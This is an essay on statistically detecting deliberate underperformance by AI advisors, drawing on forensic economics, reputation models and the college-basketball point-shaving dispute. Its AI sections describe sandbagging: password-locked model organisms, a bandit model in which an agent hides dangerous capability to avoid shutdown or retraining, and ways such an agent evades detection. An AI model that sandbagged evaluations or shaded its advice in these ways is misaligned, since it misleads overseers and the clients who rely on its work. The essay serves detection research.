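# Detecting deliberate underperformance by AI advisors from outcome statistics

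## What deliberate shading is and why single outcomes do not reveal it

Shading means deliberately advising or performing worse than one could, by an amount small enough to pass for error. Basketball players have done it for gamblers by keeping their winning margin smaller than it could have been (point shaving), and a broker can do it by steering a client towards the second-best fund. Economists, sports integrity units and medical regulators have developed statistical methods for distinguishing bad faith from chance. An AI advisor could also give slightly worse advice than it is able to on the decisions that matter to it.

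Suppose an advisor helps a company choose between two suppliers for each contract, and a year later everyone can see which choice would have been better. The advisor is right 90% of the time, but it deliberately lowers this to 88% on contracts where one favoured supplier is bidding. On one of those contracts, it recommends the worse supplier. An honest advisor would make that mistake 10% of the time and a shading advisor 12% of the time, so the mistake is only 1.2 times as likely if the advisor is shading (a likelihood ratio of 1.2). Someone who previously thought there was a 1% chance of shading should now raise that to about 1.2%.

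Even if the advisor admitted to shading, that would not show whether shading caused a particular contract to fail. Of the twelve failures in every hundred of the shading advisor's contracts, ten would have happened anyway, so the odds are five to one that any particular failure was honest. The advisor will usually have a plausible excuse too, because the easiest choices to spoil unnoticed are the close ones, where competent judges disagree.

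Even a record of 100 contracts does not reliably distinguish an honest advisor from a shading one. The honest advisor makes ten mistakes on average, but by luck alone it makes twelve or more about 30% of the time. The shading advisor averages twelve mistakes, but makes ten or fewer about a third of the time. The difference becomes clear only over thousands of decisions. In 10,000 contracts the honest advisor fails about 1,000 times, give or take 30 or so, and the shading advisor about 1,200 times. The gap is this large only if the advisor shades on every contract. If it shades only when the favoured supplier bids, and that supplier bids on one contract in ten, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.8%, so an auditor who looks only at the overall record has to detect a drop of 0.2 percentage points.

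### Error, laziness, bias and intent

Honest error is a bad result from an agent that was trying to do well. Laziness and sincere bias also look like shading from outside. A lazy advisor that skims the documents performs below its ability but does not want the decision to go wrong, and its mistakes should cluster where the work is tedious rather than where it has a stake. An advisor that sincerely believes the favoured supplier's brochure is harder to distinguish from one that is shading, because its advice tilts the same way and the clients' results may be identical. One way to tell them apart is to look at what advisors choose when their own money is at risk.

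Refusal and open lying are easier to detect than shading because a single case can reveal them. The client sees a refusal, and anyone with the facts can check a false statement, but shaded advice need not contain one.

For a person, intent means roughly that they wanted the bad result and chose their advice to bring it about. It is less obvious what intent should mean for an AI system. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a red team prepared underperforming models for others to detect. It distinguishes strategic underperformance, where a model reasons its way to doing badly in order to reach some other goal, from conditional underperformance, where a model does worse unless some trigger is present. The red team was allowed to use the conditional kind. It could "password-lock" a model by training it to do badly unless the prompt contained a certain string.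 Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they know the truth when they test a detector. The paper concedes that these models are an imperfect proxy for strategic behaviour, but defends their use because future systems may not need written-out reasoning to decide when to underperform. It adds that this assumption is probably too cautious for today's systems.

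The entry rule for those models is instructive. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when it received the password, with a statistically significant difference over 100 samples, and the password could carry no hint about how to solve the task. Nothing in the rule refers to goals or wishes. It asks for performance to depend on a circumstance that ought to make no difference, and a test on outcomes can establish no more than that. (Ten points is also five times the slip in the supplier example, and so much easier to find.)

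Such a dependence may have an innocent cause. For example, the favoured supplier's bids may be harder to judge. An advisor that shades every decision equally shows no dependence, so only outside knowledge of its ability could expose it.

### Forensic economics

Economists have spent decades looking for dependences of this sort in human behaviour. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Forensic Economics*, surveyed this work as an emerging field. The examples include teachers cheating on exams, road builders skimping on materials, unnecessary heart surgery and biased sports judging. Broulík (2020), in *What Is Forensic Economics?*, notes that the term normally refers to economics that informs legal decisions, such as the calculation of damages, and doubts that anything is gained by extending it to research that seeks only general understanding. His objection is about terminology, but it is relevant here because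 evidence that a group of agents shades on average is not yet evidence against any one member.

Large samples can reveal patterns that single outcomes do not, as a case from the Nasdaq stock market shows. Griffin and Kruger (2024), in *What is Forensic Finance?*, recount how William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed in 1994 that trading clustered at prices in quarters of a dollar and was thinner at odd eighths. Any one trade at a quarter is unremarkable, but the pattern across the market suggested that dealers were colluding to keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Ritter (2008), in *Forensic Finance*, says that practitioners, journalists and regulators tend to know the anecdotes better than academics, who can supply the large-sample patterns.

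The designs differ in how directly they measure the hidden act. In the most direct, researchers observe the act itself. *Measurement of Corruption*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the example of Barron and Olken, who observed the bribes that truck drivers paid in Indonesia. A less direct design compares two measures of the same thing. Olken did this with the official expenses of Indonesian road projects and the quantity of material actually in the road.

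A gap between reported and independent figures is more persuasive evidence of deliberate misreporting when it grows with the incentive to misreport. A research summary on Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* page (2013) describes a study in which Zinman and Zitzewitz compared the snowfall that ski resorts reported with figures from government weather stations. The resorts consistently reported more, which could be because they are built where more snow falls. But location would not explain why the gap widened at weekends, since snowfall does not depend on the day of the week. The weekend increase was larger at resorts for expert skiers and at those within driving distance of a major city.

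When no second record exists, researchers sometimes try to rule out the reason people give for their behaviour. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised in their pages, even after accounting for the funds' past returns and expenses, as Dartmouth also reports. This example is the closest of these to the supplier case because the magazines were giving advice. But the method cannot show whether an editor knowingly favoured an advertiser or had come to think well of a familiar name.

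At the far end of the range, researchers infer the act from behaviour that theory cannot otherwise explain. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes include in this category a 2004 study by Fisman and Wei, who compared the exports that Hong Kong reported sending to China with the imports that China recorded. The gaps were larger on goods with higher taxes, as one would expect from evasion, whereas careless bookkeeping would leave gaps on all sorts of goods.

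Clinical neuropsychologists use a stricter version of the same logic, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) sets out in a study of language models. A patient who cannot answer forced-choice questions will guess and score at chance level, so one who scores significantly below chance must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. A score that low is strong evidence of both ability and intent. An advisor who is right 88% of the time scores far above chance, so its record does not provide this evidence.

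Inference from patterns is safer when someone can check it independently. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, describes one such check. An algorithm had identified classrooms where teachers had probably cheated on their pupils' tests. When those classrooms took a closely monitored retest, their scores fell by more than a full grade equivalent. The retest worked because supervision removed the opportunity to cheat. A similar check on an AI advisor would require decisions where it could not shade its advice or had no reason to, and those are not always easy to arrange.

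Griffin and Kruger caution that proving misconduct exists usually requires focusing on a specific pattern with no other plausible explanation, and that this narrow focus can lead researchers to underestimate how much misconduct there is. A researcher who catches an advisor shading on one supplier's contracts has learned little about how much it shades elsewhere.

### The honest benchmark and the ways a test goes wrong

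All of these designs compare the observed outcome distribution, which is how often each possible result occurs over many decisions, with an honest benchmark, which is the distribution one would expect if nobody were shading. The benchmark serves as the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is designed to reject.

The supplier example gave the benchmark as 90%. In practice, evaluators must estimate it from other advisors, from the same advisor's record on other contracts, or from theory, and any error in the estimate biases the result. Suppose the favoured supplier's contracts are harder, so that even an honest advisor would get only 88% of them right. Evaluators who test against a 90% benchmark will then wrongly conclude that the honest advisor is underperforming deliberately, and more data will make that conclusion look stronger.

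Even with the right benchmark, luck produces errors in both directions. A rule that flags any advisor with 16 or more failures in 100 contracts will flag about 4% of honest advisors, which is its false positive rate. It will also flag about 14% of advisors who shade by two points, which is its power, the probability that a test detects shading of a given size when it is present. Lowering the threshold to 12 failures would catch about 55% of these shading advisors but also flag about 30% of honest ones. Improving both rates at once requires more decisions or a better comparison.

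How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of agents that shade (or of decisions that are shaded). If ten of 1,000 advisors shade, the stricter rule flags one or two of them, along with about 40 honest advisors, so nearly everyone flagged is innocent. If half of the 1,000 shade, the same rule flags about 70 shading advisors and 20 honest ones, so nearly four flags in five are correct. The base rate for AI advisors is largely a guess, which makes flags hard to interpret.

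### Sandbagging, and two separate questions

AI researchers usually call strategic underperformance "sandbagging", and they mostly mean underperformance on capability tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* defines it as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations" and cites work by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that leading models can underperform selectively when instructed to. This is a concern because developers and governments use such tests to judge how dangerous a model is, and a model that hides its ability would be rated less dangerous than it is.

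*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also raises the concern that models may deliberately do poor work when people use them for safety research, for monitoring other models or for producing training data. It distinguishes models that hide an ability from models that avoid acquiring one. In the second case, there is no hidden ability for a test to reveal.

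A detector that catches a model hiding its ability on a test could fail to catch an advisor deliberately giving worse advice in use. The examiner usually has an answer key and can run the test again. A model trying to pass as harmless has a reason to look weak, perhaps by a wide margin if it must score below some threshold. An advisor in use must look competent to keep its clients, so it can risk only small lapses on selected decisions. The right answer to those decisions may emerge years later or never.

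Both problems involve asking whether performance is worse than it could be and whether that is deliberate. Answering the first question requires some measure of ability, and *Propensities Please* (2026) gives this as a reason sandbagging is hard to detect, since the model's true capability may be unknown. Training can provide a partial answer. Redwood Research gives the example of fine-tuning a model on expert chess moves. If the model still plays below grandmaster level afterwards, its ability was probably below that level to begin with. If it reaches grandmaster level, it may have been capable of even better play, so the result gives only a minimum for its ability. The method also needs good examples to train on, and there may be none for advice that goes beyond what human experts can give.

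Answering the second question requires changing the model's circumstances. *Propensities Please* presents data-analysis questions either alone or with a note. The note says that the questions are part of a dangerous-capability evaluation in which models that score too high undergo a procedure that damages their abilities. The evaluation is fictional. If a model does worse with the note, its score without the note shows that it could have done better, even if its full ability is unknown. The note might still have lowered the score just by distracting the model. Ruling that out would require a control note of similar length that attaches no consequences to the score.

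## When outcomes can separate intent from error in theory

Suppose an advisor gives yes-or-no recommendations and would be right with probability p if it tried, but it secretly reverses a random share s of them. A recommendation is then right if the advisor had the right answer and left it alone, which has probability p(1 − s), or had the wrong answer and reversed it, which has probability (1 − p)s. Its overall accuracy is the sum of these, p − s(2p − 1). If p = 0.90 and the advisor reverses 5% of its recommendations, its accuracy is 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.86.

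An honest advisor with an accuracy of 0.86 produces the same outcome distribution as an advisor with an accuracy of 0.95 that reverses 10% of its recommendations, or one that is never wrong and reverses 14%. If each decision is independent of the others, any given sequence of successes and failures has the same probability for all three advisors. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore always 1, and even ten million decisions would give an auditor no reason to become more or less suspicious.

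Deliberate underperformance and honest error can predict the same outcomes, so outcomes alone cannot show intent. Economists call this an identification problem, and more outcome data cannot solve it. Asking the advisor how confident it is does not help either. If an advisor were deliberately underperforming, its confident recommendations would fail more often than its stated confidence implies, but the same would happen with an honest advisor that overestimates its ability.

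### What can break the tie

An auditor who knows the advisor's ability from some other source is in a much better position. If the auditor knows that the advisor can reach 0.90, a likelihood ratio can be used to test whether its record fits 0.86 better than 0.90. The ratio for a whole record is the product of the ratios for the individual results. Each failure is 1.4 times as probable at 0.86 as at 0.90 (0.14 divided by 0.10), and each success is about 0.956 times as probable (0.86 divided by 0.90). The product is only 2.2 for 14 failures in 100 decisions, but about 3,000 for 140 failures in 1,000 decisions.

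Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when both hypotheses are fully specified, a test that flags records whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off has at least as much power as any other test with the same false positive rate. But a ratio of 3,000 shows only that the advisor is performing below its ability, which is also true of a lazy advisor.

Outcomes can also separate intent from error when the advisor's motive changes. If the advisor is right 90% of the time when it has no stake in the decision and 86% of the time when it has one, the 90% is a benchmark for its performance when it has a stake, provided the two groups of decisions are equally hard.

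The direction of the errors also helps. If the favoured supplier is the better choice on half of 1,000 contracts, an honest advisor with an accuracy of 0.86 makes about 140 errors, 70 in the supplier's favour and 70 against it. If the advisor with an accuracy of 0.90 again reverses 50 of its recommendations, but only ones that would have gone to the rival, it also makes about 140 errors, but 95 favour the supplier and 45 go against it. That split is about 9,000 times as probable for an advisor this biased towards the supplier as for one whose errors are equally likely to go either way.

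But an advisor that sincerely overrates the supplier could produce the same 95 and 45, which would make the likelihood ratio between shading and sincere bias 1 again.

Worse-than-chance results would be the clearest sign of deliberate underperformance, as they are with the neuropsychologists' patients. But in the formula, accuracy falls below one half only when s exceeds one half, meaning that the advisor reverses most of its recommendations. Clients would soon leave such an advisor.

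### Reputation, and the cover that noise provides

The advisor in these examples shades its advice at a fixed rate, as if clients would not react. An advisor that expects clients to remember past advice would choose when to shade. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an agent with uncertain motives. The agent may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests oppose that person's. The enemy tells the truth for a while because accurate and valuable information builds the credibility that makes a later lie worth telling. It lies when the gain from deceiving now exceeds the value of being believed in future.

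In Sobel's model the advisor knows the truth, so a false report reveals the advisor as an enemy once the facts come out. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study advisors such as company insiders and market gurus, who have private information about an asset and can move its price with an announcement. This information is sometimes wrong, so even honest insiders sometimes make false announcements. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

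Honest mistakes make a wrong tip weaker evidence that a guru is an opportunist. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that a guru is an opportunist, and that honest gurus are wrong 10% of the time and opportunists 14% of the time. One wrong tip should raise their suspicion to about 26%, while one correct tip should lower it to about 19%. If honest gurus were never wrong, one wrong tip would raise it to 100%.

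In both models, the opportunist stays partly honest because it wants people to listen to it next time. An advisor that is about to be replaced, or that cares about one decision far more than all the others, has much less reason to stay honest. The investors in the example also know how often an honest guru would be wrong, which clients may not know. Without that knowledge, the investors would face the identification problem again.

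Both papers also assume that a good advisor always tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) dropped this assumption and found that concern for reputation can lead good advisors to lie too. In one of his examples, a financial advisor may be trying to off-load surplus stock. The good advisor wants what the client wants, while the bad one always wants the client to buy more. In any equilibrium where the advice carries information, the bad advisor says "buy" more often than the good one, so saying "buy" always damages the advisor's reputation, even when the asset later does well.

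Suppose a bad advisor always says "buy" and a good one reports a signal that is right 90% of the time. The bad advisor is ten times as likely as the good one to say "buy" when buying turns out badly, and still 1.1 times as likely when it turns out well. A good advisor who wants to influence the client in future therefore has a reason to say "don't buy" even when she believes the client should buy. If she cares enough about future influence, her advice is uninformative in every equilibrium.

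This is a problem for an auditor who counts errors in a supplier's favour. Honest advisors who know about the count have a reason to lean away from that supplier, so their behaviour under audit may be a poor guide to how they would otherwise behave. In Morris's model, concern for reputation also makes bad advisors less biased and helps clients learn which kind of advisor they have. Either benefit can outweigh the lost honesty, depending on the model's parameters, so Morris does not conclude that clients should ignore reputations.

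### Judging a long record

An alternative is to base consequences on the agent's record of outcomes without trying to establish intent. Radner (1985) showed in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* how this could work between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. In the simplest version, the agent's effort is its probability of success in each period, and the principal sees only successes and failures.

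Radner's solution is a "review strategy". The principal pays a fixed reward for R periods, regardless of outcomes, and then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is at least Râ − B, where â is the success rate that an efficient arrangement would call for and B is an allowance for bad luck. If the agent falls short, the two sides revert for M periods to the worse terms they would have reached in a one-off deal, and then a new review begins. Radner compares this to a "statistical quality control chart" that deters cheating.

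The allowance has to be large enough to protect an unlucky agent and small enough to constrain a dishonest one. Radner makes B proportional to R raised to a power between one half and one. Random variation in the number of successes grows only with the square root of R, so a long enough review protects an honest agent. B also shrinks as a share of R, which leaves a dishonest agent less room to underperform. With a target of 0.90 and B equal to half of R to the power 0.6, a review of 100 decisions has an allowance of about 8 and a quota of 82, and an honest agent fails about one review in 200. Over 10,000 decisions, the allowance is about 126 and the quota is 8,874. An honest agent then almost never fails, and the allowance has fallen from 8% of decisions to 1.3%.

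The review penalizes agents for falling short regardless of the reason, so an honest agent with terrible luck receives the same penalty as a shirker. It limits the total damage but does not rule out small amounts of deliberate underperformance. In the longer review, an advisor could deliberately spoil 100 contracts and still pass about four times in five.

It also leaves the agent with no reason to try for the rest of the review once the agent has met its quota. Radner points out that an agent too far behind to catch up has no reason to try either. He suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent and making the penalty grow with the shortfall. The principal could also hide the running score. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) studies arrangements in which only the principal or a mediator sees the performance signals. These can achieve things that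 public scoring cannot, but the paper finds that the gains are small under a condition on how well the signals distinguish one party's deviations from another's.

Two of Radner's assumptions are important for advisors. The agent must care about the future, since the penalty comes only after the review, and conditions in each period must be independent of those in every other period. The analysis does not in general extend to an agent that learns something at the outset that affects payoffs in every period, such as its own ability as an advisor. A principal who does not know whether the advisor can achieve 0.90 or 0.86 does not know where to set the quota.

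In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005, published 2007) limit how often people can make each claim, whereas Radner's principal counts successes. In one of their examples, two people must choose between two options. Each person prefers one option, either mildly or strongly, and the four possible preferences are equally likely. When the two disagree, the fair solution is to side with whoever cares more, but with a single decision, both people would claim to care strongly.

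If many such decisions are linked and each person must claim each of the four preferences on exactly a quarter of them, exaggerating on one decision uses up a strong claim that the person may need on another. Each person therefore does best by making strong claims where their preferences are strong. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, for a wide class of problems, the results in every equilibrium approach those of full honesty as more decisions are linked.

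The same idea could limit favouritism in the supplier example. If the company knows that the favoured supplier is the better choice half the time, it can require the advisor to recommend that supplier on exactly half the contracts. For each undeserved recommendation, the supplier then loses a deserved one on another contract. The rule will occasionally force even an honest advisor to misreport, because the true number will rarely be exactly half. On average, the advisor must misreport on about 4% of 100 contracts, or about 0.4% of 10,000. The share of forced misreports shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later corrected a bound in the 2007 paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of misreports still approaches zero as the number of decisions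 grows.

Such a quota works against an advisor that wants its favourite to win as often as possible, because the number of wins is fixed and the advisor gains nothing by recommending the favourite for the wrong contracts. It does not work against an advisor that wants the company to do badly, because that advisor can recommend the favourite on exactly half the contracts and choose the wrong half. The theorem does not cover this second case. It assumes a decision rule that gives weight to each party's wishes, where no other rule could make one party better off on average without making another worse off, and nobody would design a purchasing rule to give weight to an advisor's wish for bad purchases.

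The company must also know how often the favoured supplier is the better choice. If the true figure is 60%, a 50% quota forces an honest advisor to give wrong advice on 10% of the contracts.

### An agent that must not score too well

Radner's agent has to do well enough, whereas an AI model hiding a dangerous ability has to avoid doing too well. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models this second case as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. The agent takes 50 tests of dangerous capability, and each response scores between 0 for "totally safe" and 90 for "extremely dangerous". High scores have value to the agent in themselves, but if its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it, and it loses what it has gained. If the total stays below the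 threshold, they release the agent, and it can act freely for a further period.

The agent has five actions, with average scores ranging from 2.4 to 78.4. A fully capable agent that always took the most dangerous action would total about 3,920 over the 50 tests, far above the paper's thresholds of between 100 and 1,000. Even 100 free steps after release are worth 7,840 points to the agent, so it will give up many points during the tests to improve its chance of surviving them. Its best strategy is therefore to sandbag. With a threshold of 1,000, it takes its most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tests and then turns to weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it has to switch to the weakest action sooner and stay with it more consistently.

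The evaluators see only the sequence of scores. Dyer and colleagues compare how probable that sequence is if the agent is following the optimal sandbagging strategy with how probable it is if the agent is honestly incompetent. Their null hypothesis is sandbagging, whereas the null is usually honesty, so a false rejection means judging a sandbagging agent to be honest. They define honest incompetence narrowly, as always taking the action with the lowest average score. That action scores 0 on 95% of tests and 90 on 1%, while the most dangerous action scores 90 on 75%. A score of 90 is therefore 75 times as probable from an agent using its full ability as from the incompetent one.

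In simulations of 10,000 sequences under each hypothesis, a threshold of 500 points let the test separate the two hypotheses almost perfectly, even when the period of freedom after release was 10^200 steps. With thresholds of 200 and 100 points, the test performed worse as that period lengthened. At 100 points, it was almost useless once the agent could expect just 100 free steps.

The last few tests help explain the difference. Suppose an agent that cares almost entirely about surviving has 120 points after 46 tests. With a threshold of 500, it can safely score the maximum of 90 on all four remaining tests, because it would finish at 480. Its optimal strategy is therefore to use its full ability, and the resulting high scores expose it. With a threshold of 100, an agent can safely use its full ability only on the final test, and only if every earlier score was 0. An agent that had always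 used the weakest action would get that opportunity about 8% of the time. Otherwise it keeps behaving exactly like the incompetent agent, and the likelihood ratio for each score is 1.

A strict threshold also penalizes honest agents. The incompetent agent averages 120 points over the 50 tests, so it would reach a threshold of 100 more than half the time. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by keeping the agent from knowing how strict the test is or how much freedom would follow. Not knowing this would weaken the agent's motive to hide.

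Auditing advisors would be harder than applying this test, which relies on knowing every action's score distribution and the exact strategy a sandbagger would follow, and allows for only one kind of honest agent. An honest agent of middling ability fits neither hypothesis, but the test would still have to assign it to one of them.

Dyer and colleagues also expect that an advanced agent might realise the optimal strategy exposes it, and sandbag in a more sophisticated way. It would lose little by doing so. Using the weakest action instead of the most dangerous one on the last four tests would give up about 304 points on average, while even 100 steps of freedom are worth 7,840.

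## Winning margins and the dispute over point shaving

In college basketball, economists have tens of thousands of outcomes, a public forecast for each one, and a known motive for players to do slightly worse than they could. The forecast is the point spread, roughly how many points bookmakers expect the stronger team (the favourite) to win by. With a spread of 12, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by 13 or more, which bettors call covering the spread. A bet on the underdog pays if the underdog wins the game or loses by 11 or fewer. If the favourite wins by exactly 12, bettors get their money back.

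The spread lets a player on the favoured team cheat without losing the game. A gambler bets on the underdog and pays the player to keep the margin below 12. If the team wins by eight, the player gets both the bribe and the victory. He can also underperform in ways that are hard to notice. Stevin Smith, who shaved points for Arizona State in 1994, said he let up on defence because he thought everybody would notice wild passes or terrible shots (*Shaving Lather*, Sports Illustrated, 2006).

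Over many games, shaving of this kind should leave too many wins just short of the spread and too few just beyond it.

### How a gap of 5.5 points became 6% of favourites

Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for this footprint in 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005 in the top division of US college basketball. He first checked that the spread was a good forecast, and found that winning margins rose roughly one for one with it. He then assumed that without shaving, margins would be symmetric around the spread. If M is the favourite's winning margin and S is the spread, this means that

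P(0 < M < S) = P(S < M < 2S).

Wolfers expected that, without point shaving, a favourite with a spread of 12 would win by 1 to 11 points as often as by 13 to 23. He focused on strong favourites, those with a spread of at least 12, because they can shave the most points without risking defeat.

Strong favourites won by less than the spread in 46.2% of games, but by one to two times the spread in only 40.7%, according to figures from Wolfers quoted in *Is Point Shaving in College Basketball Widespread?* (Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar, 2016).

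Wolfers estimated the rate of shaving from this gap. When shaving stops a favourite from covering, the game moves from the upper interval to the lower one, so it counts twice in the gap. Shaving therefore moved half of 5.5%, or roughly 3%, of strong favourites' games. But about half of the teams with a bribed player would have failed to cover anyway, so shaving did not move their games between the intervals. The share of strong favourites that shaved is therefore twice 3%, or about 6%, which is about 1% of all games, or roughly 500 over the whole period.

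Luck does not plausibly explain the gap. Berkowitz and colleagues repeated the comparison on games from 2007 to 2013, which included 4,561 strong favourites, and found a gap of 5.48 points, more than five standard errors from zero. The dispute is about whether winning margins in honest games would be symmetric. Wolfers called his evidence "prima facie" and acknowledged that a test with a firmer theoretical basis would be better.

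Wolfers's test relies heavily on the symmetry assumption. Suppose that exactly half of all favourites cover the spread. The lower interval then contains half of all games minus the favourites' defeats, and the upper interval contains half of all games minus the blow-outs, meaning wins by at least twice the spread. The gap between the intervals is therefore the share of blow-outs minus the share of defeats, so honest favourites will fail the test if blow-outs are more common than defeats.

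Wolfers also found more blow-outs than expected among heavy favourites, which point shaving by favourites would not produce. Diemer and Leeds (2022) say in *The Point Spread as a Reference Point* that the later debate largely neglected this result.

### The same pattern where fixing was unlikely

If bribery caused the gap, the gap should shrink where bribery would earn little money. In *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, Bernhardt and Heston (2010) tested this in two ways. The first used changes in the spread before the game. Gamblers who have fixed a game bet on the underdog, which should lead bookmakers to lower the spread. The spread widened before 4,350 games and stayed the same or fell before 4,956 (University of Illinois press release on the working paper, *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*). The pattern of margins was very similar in both groups.

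Careful gamblers might have kept their bets too small to move the spread, so Bernhardt and Heston also examined games between lesser teams for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no spread. They estimated a spread for these games from published ratings of team strength, adjusted for home advantage. Teams again won by slightly less than the estimate more often than by slightly more.

A local bookmaker might still have taken bets on these games, but probably not enough to make a bribe worthwhile. Borghesi (2008) notes in *Widespread Corruption in Sports Gambling* that fixers need to place very large bets, which local bookmakers generally won't accept. The games without a spread are therefore a better benchmark than assumed symmetry, because they show what margins look like when almost nobody has a reason to shave points.

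Borghesi made a similar comparison with professional sport, using 28,905 games from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 6,015 from the National Football League. He found the same unusual patterns and argued that professionals earn too much to risk their careers for a bribe. This comparison is weaker, because not every professional is rich or secure. *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the debate, cites a thesis by Jonathan Gibbs arguing that marginal and ageing players have less to lose. The review replies that such players also have less influence over the result. It also cites one study, by Schmidt and Stuck, that did not find the pattern in college football.

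Paul and Weinbach (2011) looked for the fixers' bets directly, using sportsbooks' records of how many bets customers placed on each side. They found no unusual betting in games with large favourites. But according to the review, George Diemer objected that they had counted bets, not dollars. One insider's huge bet on the underdog would barely change the count. In his reply, *Comment on "Investigating Allegations of Point-shaving in NCAA Basketball"*, Diemer (2012) also says they gave too little weight to fixers' incentive to avoid detection.

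Borghesi and Dare (2009), in *A test of the widespread-point-shaving theory*, examined points scored and points conceded separately. Bookmakers also forecast the two teams' combined score, which together with the spread implies an expected score for each team. With a combined score of 140 and a spread of 14, for example, the expected scores are 77 for the favourite and 63 for the underdog. Strong favourites conceded slightly fewer points than expected, whereas they would have conceded more if players were shaving as Smith did. Their own scores were not significantly below expectations. Borghesi and Dare concluded that strong favourites may be the least likely teams to shave. A few dozen fixed games would not show up in an average over thousands, but the result is hard to reconcile with shaving on the scale that Wolfers proposed.

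### How honest teams produce skewed margins

Several of these economists suspected that the explanation was ordinary coaching. A team with a late lead holds on to the ball, while its opponent shoots quickly and fouls deliberately to get the ball back. *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?* (Gregory, 2017) uses a simple two-stage game to explain why these changes in play would skew the margins even though both teams make them.

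Team A is at least as strong as team B, and each cares only about having more points at the end. Before each stage, each team chooses a level of risk, σ, between 0 and 1. A team scores most on average at some intermediate level of risk, and less if it plays very cautiously or very wildly. If μ(σ) is this average, A's margin in the second stage is

X₂ = μ(σ_A) − μ(σ_B) + (σ_A + σ_B)Z + Δ,

where Δ is A's advantage in strength and Z is luck, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A leads by X₁ after the first stage, its chance of winning depends on the ratio

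(X₁ + μ(σ_A) − μ(σ_B) + Δ) / (σ_A + σ_B).

The numerator of this ratio is the margin A can expect at the end, and the denominator is how much luck could change it. When A expects to win, it wants luck to matter less, so it plays more cautiously than it would to score as many points as possible. B wants luck to matter more, so it takes extra risks. Both teams give up some points on average to improve their chances of winning.

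When both teams make their best choices, A would lose as many points by playing slightly more cautiously as B would by taking slightly more risk. If these marginal losses rise at the same rate, both teams give up the same number of points in total and the final margin is symmetric. If A's marginal loss rises more slowly, A can add more caution before its marginal loss matches B's, and it gives up more points in total than B. A's lead then tends to shrink, or to grow more slowly than it otherwise would.

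The margins are skewed because a team can lose only so many points by playing cautiously, so the loss levels off as the lead grows. If A lost the same fraction of every lead, the margins would bunch closer together without becoming skewed.

Suppose A would outscore B by 8 points in the second stage if both teams maximised their points, and A's lead after the first stage is equally likely to be 0, 8 or 16. Ignoring luck in the second stage, A would win by 8, 16 or 24, and these margins are symmetric around 16. Now suppose caution doesn't change A's final margin if the scores are level after the first stage, but reduces it by 3 points if A leads by 8 or 16. A's winning margins become 8, 13 and 21, with an average of 14. If bookmakers set the spread at 14, then even without any bribery A will win without covering in two cases out of three.

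This also answers Diemer and Leeds's objection that bettors would anticipate predictable coaching and the spread would adjust. The spread of 14 already reflects A's caution. But it is only one number, so it can match the centre of the distribution without making the distribution symmetric.

In theory, honest margins could also skew the other way, and Wolfers's test would then underestimate shaving. This would happen if teams gave up fewer points on average by taking risks than by playing cautiously. Gregory built a fuller model to find out which approach gives up fewer points in practice. In the model, the attacking team gets a chance to shoot every second after the first five seconds of a possession. It either takes the shot or waits for a better one, and it loses the ball if it has not shot within 35 seconds.

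He estimated the model from the first halves of 5,258 games, with separate estimates for favourites and underdogs at six levels of the spread. Teams have little reason to stall or hurry in the first half. Using only first-half data also excluded the late-game play he wanted to explain, which might include point shaving. The results implied that stalling is less harmful to a team than hurrying.

Gregory then simulated second halves starting from symmetric half-time leads, so that any skew had to come from how the teams played after the break. When teams maximised points on every possession, the final margins were nearly symmetric. Optimal stalling and hurrying skewed the margins, and once he also allowed deliberate fouls, they closely matched those of real games. Applied to these simulated honest games, Wolfers's test gave a point-shaving rate of about 7% among favourites in the two groups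 with the highest spreads (above 16 points), which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate it gave for the real games.

Real teams also stall and hurry as the model predicts. In the last five minutes, a ten-point change in the favourite's lead altered the length of the average possession by more than two seconds, compared with just over a tenth of a second in the first half.

The match does not prove that every real game was honest. Gregory assumed that teams care only about winning, and he notes that the margins would be less skewed if teams also cared about the size of the win. Honest play might therefore produce somewhat less than his estimate of 7%, which would leave room for some shaving. But the gap can no longer support Wolfers's estimate of 6%, because honest play alone could account for all of it.

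### What is left of the estimate

Overtime is another innocent explanation for part of the gap. Teams that are level after normal time play on until one of them wins, usually by a small margin. In the later sample, 100 games with strong favourites went to overtime. The favourites won 69 of them but never covered the spread. Leaving out overtime games reduced the gap from 5.48 to 4.06 points.

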